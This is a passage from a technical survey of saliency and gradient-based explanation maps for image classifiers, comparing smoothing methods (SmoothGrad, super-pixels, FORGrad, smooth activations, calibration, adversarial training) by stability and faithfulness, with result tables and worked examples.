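$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{\top}A(x) - \big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

To measure a map's infidelity, one subtracts a random change $I$ from the image, uses the map to predict how far the output will fall, and averages the squared error over many such changes. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, smoothing a map lowers its maximum sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not increase its infidelity. The taxonomy concludes that the real conflict is between describing the model at one point and describing its average behavior over the surrounding region.

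To measure the trade-off, Ye and Farnia split 1 million ImageNet training images in half, trained a ResNet50 on each half, and compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. As $\sigma$ increased, the distance between the maps fell and the fidelity error rose. Averaging gradients that partly cancel also makes the maps' values smaller, which itself reduces the distance, so the fall is not conclusive. Ye and Farnia also report the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns and is 1 for identical pictures, and the overlap between the 500 most important pixels in each map, which does not depend on scale. The table shows some of the results for a $\sigma$ of 15% of the pixel range.

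| Difference between the networks | Method | SSIM before | SSIM after | Overlap before | Overlap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Plain gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training images | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Training procedure | Plain gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
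| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Plain gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

The overlap increased in all 16 comparisons that Ye and Farnia made, and SSIM increased in 13. But most of the important pixels still differed between the maps. An overlap of 0.061 means the two maps share about 57 of their top 500 pixels, and smoothing raises that number to about 109.

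SSIM alone can mislead because two smooth maps can look alike and still have their peaks in different places. Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM of 0.872 before any smoothing, yet they shared only about 99 of their top 500 pixels. Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM to the maps' concentrated, block-like patterns.

### Averaging over super-pixels

In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made maps more repeatable by averaging gradients over neighbouring pixels instead of over noisy copies of the image. They divided each photograph into super-pixels, small regions of similar colour and texture, and gave every pixel its region's average gradient.

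Suppose two networks give the four pixels of a region the gradients (3, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 2, 2). The distance between these is 2.83, but both sets average 2, so averaging over the region reduces the distance to zero. Gong and colleagues prove that averaging never increases the distance between a trained network's map and the map of an ideal network trained on unlimited data, if both maps use the same regions. However, the proof holds for any regions, even a single one covering the whole image. In the example, averaging also hides that the most important pixel differs between the networks.

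Gong and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They also compared two EfficientNet-B0 networks trained on ImageNet, which they took from different software packages. SSIM between the networks' maps was low for almost all the pixel-based methods, and super-pixels raised it substantially. Some of this gain probably arises because the regions depend only on the image, so the two networks' maps share the same outlines, and shared outlines raise SSIM.

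The averaging did not seriously damage faithfulness. For plain gradients, the insertion score rose from 54.2% to 62.9% and the deletion score barely changed (14.0% to 13.8%). With square regions instead of super-pixels, the deletion score was much worse, at 21.4%, so it matters that the regions follow the contents of the image. For Integrated Gradients, super-pixels improved insertion but worsened deletion, from 11.3% to 13.4%. Very large super-pixels reduced SSIM and faithfulness, and Gong and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 2,000 regions per image.

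### Different settings, and agreement between different models

Before these remedies appeared, *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) examined how far maps depend on settings that users often choose arbitrarily. It tested seven methods on 1,735 ImageNet images. LIME's maps could change when only the random seed changed. In maps made by sliding a patch over the image, the highlighted area around a small tennis ball grew with the patch. For a large ball, the smaller patches produced a blank map. Changing the patch size by one pixel left the maps almost identical, but the localisation scores had a standard deviation of about 10% of their average.

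The same study shows a risk of using agreement as a goal. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. The two networks' plain gradients differed, with an SSIM of 0.518 in one example. Applying SmoothGrad to only the ordinary network made its map more similar to the other network's plain gradient, raising the SSIM to 0.667 with 50 noisy copies and 0.738 with 800. A user could wrongly conclude that the two networks work in similar ways.

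Whether maps from different networks should agree depends on what the maps are used for. Ye and Farnia suggest that someone looking for the cause of a particular network's mistake needs a map close to that network's gradient. Someone using networks to learn about the world, for example to find which part of the retina shows signs of anaemia, needs results that do not depend on the choice of training images.

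### When a map has to change

A map that ignores its input, such as the same grey square for every image, is perfectly stable on every measure in this section. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* acknowledges that lowering sensitivity too far could push an explanation towards this "vacuous constant explanation". It also notes that an explanation may be sensitive because the model itself is sensitive.

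The two-halves model is an example of this. When the right half becomes the brighter one, the output stops depending on the left half, so a faithful gradient map has to switch sides. A map that stayed on the left would be more stable but wrong. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes variants of relative input stability that compare the change in the map with the change in the network's internal representation or output, instead of the change in the image. These variants can allow for some changes in the model's behaviour, but the output-based one would not help here, because the output falls by only about 0.1%, from 4.005 to 4, while the map changes completely.

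In their analysis of ERIG, Myana and colleagues try to separate justified from unjustified change in a map by splitting the change into two parts. One part comes from changes in the network's output along the path, which they think a faithful method should show. The other comes from changes in the pixels' shares, and its upper limit falls as the temperature rises. But at very high temperatures every pixel receives the same share, so the map no longer distinguishes between pixels. In their experiments, LINV kept rising with the temperature and instability levelled off at a low value, while faithfulness and localisation peaked at a temperature of about 3 and then declined.

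## Whether roughness is noise or part of the model

Smoothing makes explanation maps more repeatable but removes part of their content. This loses nothing if the removed part had no bearing on the network's output, but it makes the map less faithful if that part described how the network works. For SmoothGrad, one can work out exactly what is removed.

### The blurred model behind SmoothGrad

Take a network's class score $f$ and define a second model, $f_\sigma$, whose score for an image $x$ is the average of the network's scores for noisy copies of $x$:

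$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Changing a pixel of $x$ changes the same pixel in every noisy copy by the same amount, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad with an unlimited number of copies. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) state the general result that SmoothGrad is the plain gradient of a different model, the original blurred with Gaussian noise. The blur averages the model's score over nearby images rather than blurring the photograph or the map.

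The user averages a limited number of copies, $n$. *AdaptGrad* (2024) describes the result as a Monte Carlo estimate, in which $\sigma$ determines the value that the average approaches as $n$ grows. The random error in each pixel shrinks with the square root of $n$, so averaging 50 copies leaves about a seventh of the spread that the gradient has from copy to copy. Some of the grain in a SmoothGrad map may therefore come from the sampling. Adding copies reduces this error but does not make the map converge to the plain gradient. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) similarly describes a related estimator, which needs only the scores of the noisy copies, as unbiased for the gradient of the blurred function but biased for the gradient of the original.

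The blurred model can be very different from the network. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a $\sigma$ of 0.15, the noise added to an image of 150,528 values has a length of about 58. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 is a change of length 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that the properties of such surrogates are unknown, including how well they classify. For SmoothGrad, a user could check how well the surrogate classifies by averaging the network's scores over the noisy copies.

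Wang and colleagues also prove that if the model's output never exceeds $F$ in size, moving the image by a distance $d$ changes its SmoothGrad map by at most $2Fd/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. Doubling the noise level cuts this limit to a quarter. The limit is the same for every model with the same $F$, however erratic, so a stable SmoothGrad map is not evidence that the network itself is stable.

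### A slope that swings while the output barely moves

A model with one input shows what the blur removes. Let

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(200x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 2\cos(200x)$$

The output is a straight line plus a ripple of amplitude 0.01. Yet the slope swings between −1 and 3, because differentiating multiplies the ripple's amplitude by its frequency, 200. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ leaves the straight line unchanged and multiplies the ripple by $e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}$.

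| Width of the blur | Ripple that remains | Range of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −1 to 3 |
| 0.005 | 61% | −0.21 to 2.21 |
| 0.02 | 0.03% | 0.9993 to 1.0007 |

The raw and blurred slopes are both correct, but for changes of different sizes. At $x = \pi/200$ (about 0.0157), the raw slope is −1 and the slope after a blur of width 0.02 is almost exactly 1. The next table uses each slope to predict how the output changes when $x$ increases.

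| Increase in $x$ | Actual change | Raw slope predicts | Blurred slope predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.00099 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.0039 | −0.0031 | −0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The raw slope measures the effect of a tiny change, and the blurred slope measures the effect of a larger one. The middle row corresponds to one grey level in an ordinary image file, so the ripple can matter even for changes that a camera could record. But removing the ripple alters the output by at most 0.01, so it can decide the classification only if two classes are almost tied. SmoothGrad's usual noise levels, 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale, would remove the ripple entirely.

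Smilkov and colleagues thought the grain in real gradient maps was mostly of this harmless kind. They pointed out that usual training methods give no reason to expect derivatives to vary smoothly, and that ReLU networks don't have a continuous gradient. The slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, although the score does not. However, their plot of a fluctuating derivative didn't show how much the class score changed over the same inputs. They also left open whether SmoothGrad works for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

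### Roughness from the layers of the network

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, treat the high frequencies in gradient maps as contamination. Across 1,000 images, they found that gradient methods produce maps with more high-frequency power than methods that only alter the image and observe the output. They traced much of this power to max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

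Suppose a pooling window contains the values 5, 4.9, 1 and 0. Max-pooling outputs 5, so backpropagation assigns the whole gradient to the first position and zero to the other three. Across many windows, this produces isolated spikes. Average-pooling would give each position a quarter of the gradient. In ResNet50, Muzellec and colleagues saw high-frequency power jump at each max-pooling step between the network's main blocks. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, but a version with average-pooling clearly diverged from that trend.

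The untrained network is good evidence that learning did not create this roughness, but that doesn't make the roughness an error. A very small change to the value 4.9 has no effect on the layer's output, but raising it by 0.2 makes it the largest value and raises the output to 5.1. As in the sine example, the gradient is accurate for tiny changes but misleading for larger ones.

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the high frequencies carry information. They used the gradient to predict the network's output for altered images,

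$$f(x+\epsilon) \approx f(x) + \epsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

and compared the error with that of a gradient whose high frequencies they had filtered out. The filtered gradient did almost as well, and better than zeros, random noise or a gradient with its pixels shuffled. They concluded that the high frequencies are noise. But the outcome of such a test depends on which alterations one tries. If the alteration is smooth, such as a gradual brightening from left to right, the high-frequency part of the gradient adds nothing to the prediction, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Only alterations with fine detail can show whether the network responds to fine detail.

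Their remedy, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. For each network and method, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest insertion score minus deletion score on 1,280 images, then evaluated it on a different 1,280. On ResNet50, this score rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for plain gradients and from 0.24 to 0.31 for Integrated Gradients. A second faithfulness measure, which removes random sets of pixels and correlates their importance with the drop in the output, hardly changed (0.40 to 0.39 for plain gradients and 0.39 to 0.38 for Integrated Gradients).

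Muzellec and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to a bias in the second measure, on which even random maps score better if they contain more high frequencies. An opposite bias could explain part of the gain on the first measure, since the insertion test tends to favour spread-out maps. Using separate images rules out overfitting to particular photographs, but not a bias in the score that determined the cut-off.

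Unlike SmoothGrad, FORGrad smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels, so it would turn the correct map of the checkerboard model into uniform grey.

### Roughness that depends on the training run

A second explanation for the grain is chance. Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. The networks were about equally accurate, at 87.4 to 89.1%. For each test image, the researchers computed the average of the 30 maps, $\mu$, and the standard deviation of each pixel across the maps, $s$. They then divided the length of one by the length of the other:

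$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert}$$

A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below 1 means that the maps differ more than they have in common. For plain gradients on ResNet18, the SNR was 0.589. At this ratio, the pattern that the networks share accounts for only about a quarter of a single map's average squared length, which is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert s\rVert^2$. This may be a slight overestimate, because 30 unrelated maps would have a measured ratio of almost 0.2.

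The table gives the ratios for three types of network on Imagenette. SHAP divides the output among the features using a rule from game theory. Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients rather than plain gradients.

| Method | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.363 | 3.171 | 1.370 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.919 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.725 |
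| SmoothGrad | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.724 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.978 |
| Plain gradient | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.585 |
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.418 |

Only Grad-CAM's ratio exceeds 1. Averaging over noisy copies of the image did not raise the ratio of Integrated Gradients on any of the three networks, although it did on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. (The two methods' averages cover different numbers of images, so small differences mean little.) The lack of improvement on the three networks suggests that much of the variation between training runs consists of broader differences that averaging over nearby images does not remove. Woerl and colleagues saw such differences in some of the plain gradient maps, where the highlighted area barely overlapped the one in the average map.

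They then looked for the causes of this variation. In a separate comparison, starting all networks from the same weights raised the ratio from 0.694 to 0.830, so the random order of the training images must also account for some of it. In small networks trained on pictures of clothing, more layers lowered the ratio and more channels per layer raised it. The largest drop came from adding nonlinear steps such as ReLU or max-pooling.

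Averaging the maps of many independently trained networks removes this variation. The noise falls with the square root of the number of networks, which improves the ratio about 5.5-fold for 30 networks and sevenfold for 50. But the average map also belongs to a different model. For plain gradients, one can write

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla f_k(x) = \nabla\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x)\right)$$

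where $f_1, \dots, f_m$ are the scores of the $m$ networks. The average map is the gradient of an ensemble, a model that averages the scores of all the networks. Suppose one network computes $2x_1$ and another $2x_2$. Their maps are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the average is (1, 1). This is right for the ensemble but wrong for both networks, because neither uses both inputs.

If a hospital uses only the first network, the average map would therefore give it a false account of that network's decisions. Woerl and colleagues do not claim that the average map explains a single network. They use the classifier mainly as a tool for learning about the data, for example which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. The variation they call noise is unrelated to the data but can still be part of how a particular network works. They suspect that some of it arises because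 different networks focus on different features of the same class. They also say that the variation does not make any single map wrong, and that a method that follows each network closely might show more of it.

### Roughness as a sign of sharp changes in the model

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the grain reflects a network's reliance on high-frequency information. Their theorem connects two kinds of frequency. The first is how quickly the network's output changes as pixel values change, like the 200 in the sine example. The second is how quickly the map changes from one pixel to the next. Under the theorem, the high-frequency ends of the two spectra fade at corresponding rates for images and other data in which neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated. A network whose output changes more sharply should therefore have a rougher gradient map.

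The argument runs as follows:

1. Treat the trained network as a weighted sum of similarities to its training images, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$. The function $k$, called a kernel, measures similarity. For ReLU networks, theory suggests a kernel close to $e^{-|x-x'|}$, which has a sharp peak where the two inputs are equal.
2. Take one training image and the image to be explained, and compare them along a row of pixels. Somewhere in the row, the second image changes from darker than the first to brighter.
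3. Neighbouring pixels have similar values, so near this crossing the difference between the images is roughly a straight line.
4. At the crossing, the slope of the kernel jumps from 1 to −1. Two adjacent pixels of almost the same brightness therefore get opposite values in the map. With a rounded kernel such as $e^{-(x-x')^2}$, the slope would pass gradually through zero and the map would be smooth there.

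Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, without proof, that the features a network learns are as strongly correlated between neighbouring pixels as the images are. They also acknowledge that their assumptions exclude sharp edges. The theorem does not cover low frequencies.

A further weakness is that the proof applies the kernel to one pixel at a time. If similarity depends on the ordinary distance between whole images, $k = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert}$, the derivative for pixel $i$ is

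$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial x_i} = -\,k(x,x')\,\frac{x_i-x'_i}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

This passes smoothly through zero where the two images cross, although the kernel still has a sharp peak. The theorem therefore depends on the pixel-by-pixel simplification. In the experiments, which do not depend on it, networks trained with smoother activation functions had smoother maps.

Even if rough maps come from sharp changes in the network, that does not show that the network relies on those changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues themselves describe the gradient as a filter that emphasises high frequencies. In the sine example, it turns a ripple of height 0.01 into one of height 2, twice the slope of the straight line. A rough map can thus correctly show that the ripple exists but greatly exaggerate its effect on the output. Mehrpanah and colleagues also note that random initialisation can create sharp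 changes at arbitrary places, which fits the differences Woerl and colleagues found between training runs.

Mehrpanah and colleagues agree with Muzellec and colleagues that the network's design causes much of the roughness. But Muzellec and colleagues regard filtering as repairing the gradient, while Mehrpanah and colleagues regard it as replacing the model with a surrogate.

### The explanation gap

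To measure how far a surrogate departs from the model, Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap:

$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f) = \int_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde f(x)\rVert^2\,dx$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the surrogate that a method in effect explains, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the training data. In the sine example, a blur of width 0.02 changes the model's output by at most 0.01. But the average squared difference between the original and blurred slopes is 2.0, which is two thirds of the original's average squared slope of 3.

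The gap is zero for a plain gradient, because the surrogate is then the model itself, so the gap cannot detect the faults of plain gradients. For example, the plain gradient of $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$ gives no credit to the only input, yet its gap is zero. The gap measures distance from the plain gradient, which is the same as unfaithfulness only if the explanation is meant to describe the effect of infinitesimal changes.

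For SmoothGrad, one can measure this distance by subtracting one map from the other, much as Ye and Farnia did for their fidelity error. Other methods, such as Grad-CAM, don't come with an explicit surrogate whose gradient one could compute. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore use a proxy, the change in expected frequency (the average spatial frequency of a map, weighted by power):

$$\Delta\mathrm{EF} = \lvert \mathrm{EF}(\text{plain gradient}) - \mathrm{EF}(\text{explanation map})\rvert$$

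Mehrpanah and colleagues justify the proxy by showing that, for the sharply peaked kernel, the gap and the proxy grow and shrink at the same rate when the kernel's width becomes very small or very large. This scaling argument does not show that the two agree for any particular pair of maps, and they say the proxy is mainly useful for comparing methods with one another.

The table gives their averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. The first network is a small convolutional network with ReLU, trained on Imagenette. The other two are ResNet50 and the transformer ViT-B16, both trained on ImageNet. "EF" is expected frequency and "gap" is the proxy.

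| Method | Small network: EF | Gap | ResNet50: EF | Gap | ViT-B16: EF | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.263 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.247 | 0.017 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.253 | 0.010 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.294 | 0.031 | 0.222 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.254 | 0.009 | 0.224 | 0.003 |
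| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.133 (corrected) | 0.130 | 0.181 | 0.041 |
| LRP | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.282 | 0.019 | – | – |

The original entry for Grad-CAM on ResNet50 is 1.133, which is almost certainly a typo for 0.133. A value of 1.133 would make Grad-CAM's maps by far the roughest in the table and give a gap of 0.870. A value of 0.133 gives exactly the stated gap of 0.130 and fits the smooth appearance of Grad-CAM maps.

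With that correction, Grad-CAM has the largest gap on both ImageNet networks, and SmoothGrad has the largest on the small network. SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency by 27% on the small network, by 6% on ResNet50 and by less than 1% on the transformer. Guided Backpropagation makes maps smoother on the small network and rougher on ResNet50, but both changes count as a gap because the proxy takes the absolute value.

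These figures cannot show that smoother maps are less faithful, because the proxy counts any gain in smoothness as an equal loss of faithfulness, whatever the method does to the map. For every method that lowers the expected frequency, the expected frequency and the gap add up to the plain gradient's expected frequency. On the small network, the sum is 0.390 for SmoothGrad (0.286 + 0.104), Guided Backpropagation (0.300 + 0.090) and Grad-CAM (0.293 + 0.097).

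### Different maps with no gap

A gap of zero can occur because two methods produce the same map. Guided Backpropagation changes only how gradients pass back through ReLU, and ViT-B16 uses a different activation function, so the method returns the plain gradient. But Integrated Gradients also has a gap of only 0.001 on this network, although it averages gradients along a path and multiplies them by the difference between image and baseline. Its maps can have nearly the same average frequency as plain gradients and still rank the pixels differently.

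A clearer test uses the model that adds up each half of a 4 by 4 image and outputs the larger sum. If the left half is brighter, the correct gradient map has ones on the left and zeros on the right. Shifting this map two pixels to the right, with pixels wrapping around at the edge, puts all the ones on the half where the gradient is zero. Every pixel is now wrong, and the squared distance between the maps is 16. But the shift doesn't change the map's power at any frequency, so the proxy is zero. This insensitivity to position is useful for measuring roughness but not faithfulness, which depends on where the important pixels are.

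Reversing the sign of every value also leaves the power unchanged, so the proxy is still zero even though the map now ranks the pixels that count most strongly towards the class last. The proxy is also zero for a map that keeps the strength of every wave in the plain gradient but shifts the waves at random against each other, which would destroy any recognisable shape. Even two maps with different power spectra can give a proxy of zero, because it compares only their average frequencies.

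A map with a gap above zero differs from the plain gradient, but a map with a gap of zero is not necessarily close to the plain gradient, let alone faithful to the model. If the plain gradient maps were shuffled among the 1,000 test images so that each image received another image's map, the average expected frequency would stay the same.

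## Maps made smoother by changing the model

SmoothGrad and FORGrad smooth a network's maps without changing the network. Researchers can also change the network so that its plain gradients are smoother. In the earlier example, $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(200x)$, SmoothGrad gives a slope of about 1, although the model's own slope swings between −1 and 3. If a newly trained model learns $g(x) = x$ instead, its plain gradient is 1 everywhere, so its map is both smooth and exact. But that map is exact only for $g$, and explaining $f$'s decisions still requires the gradient of $f$.

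Whether $g$ is the better model depends on the data, but its map is equally smooth either way. On new examples, $g$ will do at least as well as $f$ if the ripple in $f$ was an accident of training, but worse if the quantity the models predict really has a ripple.

### Smooth activation functions

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. Softplus is a rounded version:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right)$$

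With $\beta = 0.9$, the slope of softplus rises gradually from 0.1 at $x = -2.4$ to 0.9 at $x = 2.4$. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show why this rounding should steady a gradient map. For a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, the gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. If the image moves by a distance $d$, the gradient moves by at most

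$$\max|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,d$$

For softplus, the largest value of $H''$ is $\beta/4$. For ReLU there is no such limit, because its slope jumps.

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained small convolutional networks that differed only in their activation function. On Imagenette, replacing ReLU with softplus at $\beta = 0.9$ lowered the expected frequency of the plain gradient by 48%, from 0.390 to 0.202 (values multiplied by 10,000). Applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network lowered it only to 0.286. On the softplus network, SmoothGrad lowered it only slightly further, to 0.196.

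The explanation gap is zero for both networks, as it is for any plain gradient. But if someone used the softplus network's map to explain the ReLU network, the proxy based on expected frequency would give a gap of 0.390 − 0.202 = 0.188, compared with 0.104 for SmoothGrad.

These networks were also weak classifiers. ReLU networks learn faster, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped the Imagenette training at a validation accuracy of 60% to compare networks at equal performance. (The ResNet18 networks that Woerl and colleagues trained on Imagenette reached 87 to 89%.) Without this cap, networks with smoother activations were less accurate, and the link between $\beta$ and high frequencies was less clear. Mehrpanah and colleagues expected the lower accuracy because these networks are less able to learn fine detail. If they are right, some of the roughness that softplus removes comes from detail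 that helps a network classify. But they also note that ReLU networks have better-established methods for choosing the starting weights, so the softplus networks may just have trained less well.

A smooth activation function does not always lead to a smoother map. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the transformer ViT-B16 on Imagenette, the expected frequency was slightly higher with the smooth GELU than with ReLU (0.248 against 0.239). In convolutional networks, batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, greatly increased the high frequencies. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made almost no difference.

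In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues had already tried softplus in the image classifier Inception. They also replaced max-pooling with LogSumExp, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. In the earlier pooling window (5, 4.9, 1, 0), LogSumExp gives 52% of the gradient to the first position and 47% to the second, while max-pooling gives all of it to the first. Both replacements lowered infidelity, the error when the map is used to predict changes in the model's output. Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that the explanations had become more reliable.

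They showed this on very few examples and do not mention retraining Inception after the replacements, even though the replacements change what the network computes. In the same pooling window, for example, the output rises from 5 to 5.66.

Low infidelity is not a sign of a good model either. In another experiment, Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception's last layer with random numbers, which makes its classifications meaningless. Over ten images, the average infidelity of Integrated Gradients nevertheless fell from 2.84 to 0.06. The probable reason is that the random layer produced smaller outputs, since infidelity is a squared error and depends on their scale. (Randomising further layers raised it above 1,000.)

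### Calibration

Calibration changes a network much less. The simplest form, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by one number $T$ before the network converts them to probabilities, which keeps the classes in the same order. If two classes have scores of 6 and 0, the network's confidence in the first class is 99.8%. Setting $T = 3$ lowers it to 88.1%.

For the plain gradient of a probability $p_c$, the effect of $T$ is

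$$\nabla p_c = \frac{p_c}{T}\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_j p_j\,\nabla S_j\Big)$$

With two classes, this is always a multiple of the difference between the two score gradients, so temperature scaling rescales the map's values without changing its pattern. With more classes, it can also change the pattern, because the probabilities $p_j$ set the weights in the sum.

Scafarto and colleagues calibrated networks for three collections of photographs and compared the maps before and after calibration on 2,500 images from each. Thresholded total variation fell mostly for the two methods that alter the image and observe the probability, Fong and Vedaldi's mask search and RISE. Their deletion areas fell too. Neither measure changed much for plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Calibration also made the mask search considerably more stable, but not most other methods. When Scafarto and colleagues varied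 the temperature for the mask search, the deletion area was smallest at the temperature that calibrated the network.

Temperature can affect a deletion score even if the map stays the same. Suppose deleting some pixels reduces the difference between two class scores from 6 to 3. With $T = 1$, the probability falls from 99.8% to 95.3%, a relative drop of 4.5%. With $T = 3$, it falls from 88.1% to 73.1%, a relative drop of 17%. Scafarto and colleagues checked for this effect by deleting regions in random order. The curves were similar before and after calibration, which suggests that most of the gain came from the maps.

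Temperature scaling only divides the network's class scores by a constant. A smoother mask after scaling therefore shows that the mask search works better with the scaled scores, not that the network now relies on cleaner features.

### Why adversarial training makes maps sparser

In adversarial training, an algorithm changes each training image to make the network fail, moving every pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, and the network learns from the altered images. For a linear model $f(x) = w\cdot x$, the worst such change moves the output by

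$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Since the weights are also the gradient, training against these changes penalises the sum of the absolute values in the gradient map. Such penalties tend to set weak values to exactly zero.

Suppose a signal $s$ appears in two pixels, with the values $2s$ and $s$, and a model has to output $2s$. The weights (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0) both do this perfectly:

| Weights | Worst change in output if each pixel moves by up to $\epsilon$ | Spread of the output if each pixel has independent noise of spread $\sigma$ |
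|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 $\epsilon$ | 0.89 $\sigma$ |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 $\epsilon$ | 1.0 $\sigma$ |

Adversarial training favours the weights (1, 0). The resulting map has only one nonzero pixel and is exact, because the model ignores the other pixel. But the other pixel still carries the signal, and a model with the weights (0.8, 0.4) would use it. The sparser model resists attacks better but is more affected by random noise.

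*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks, using a training problem that closely resembles adversarial training with a penalty on large weights. As the numbers of training examples and neurons grow and $\epsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected error. Among all such classifiers, this one minimizes a combination of complexity and average absolute gradient.

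In this limit, the penalty only affects the choice between classifiers that are equally good on unaltered images, so the sparser gradients don't indicate higher accuracy. The penalty favours concentrated maps, but these need not be smooth, because it doesn't depend on differences between neighbouring pixels.

### Smoothing inside the network

Bhusal and colleagues therefore combined adversarial training with a smoothing step inside the network. After the first block of layers, a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter blurs each feature map $A$. A layer with learned weights then mixes the blurred maps, and the network adds the result to the original:

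$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times 1}\big(G(A)\big)$$

The step remains in place when the network classifies new images, so the plain gradient is exact for this network. The original feature map also passes through unblurred, so the network can still use fine detail.

They trained an ordinary version of each network, an adversarially trained version, and a version with both adversarial training and smoothing. They used a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for Imagenette. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 10% of its range on the first two datasets and up to 1/255 of its range on Imagenette.

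The table gives the results for plain gradients. The map measures are averages over 1,000 images per dataset. "ROS" is relative output stability, the relative change in a map divided by the change in the class scores, and lower is better. "ROAD" is a faithfulness test that replaces the most important pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours and measures the drop in the output, and higher is better.

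| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | ROS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | With smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
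| CIFAR-10 | With smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | With smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

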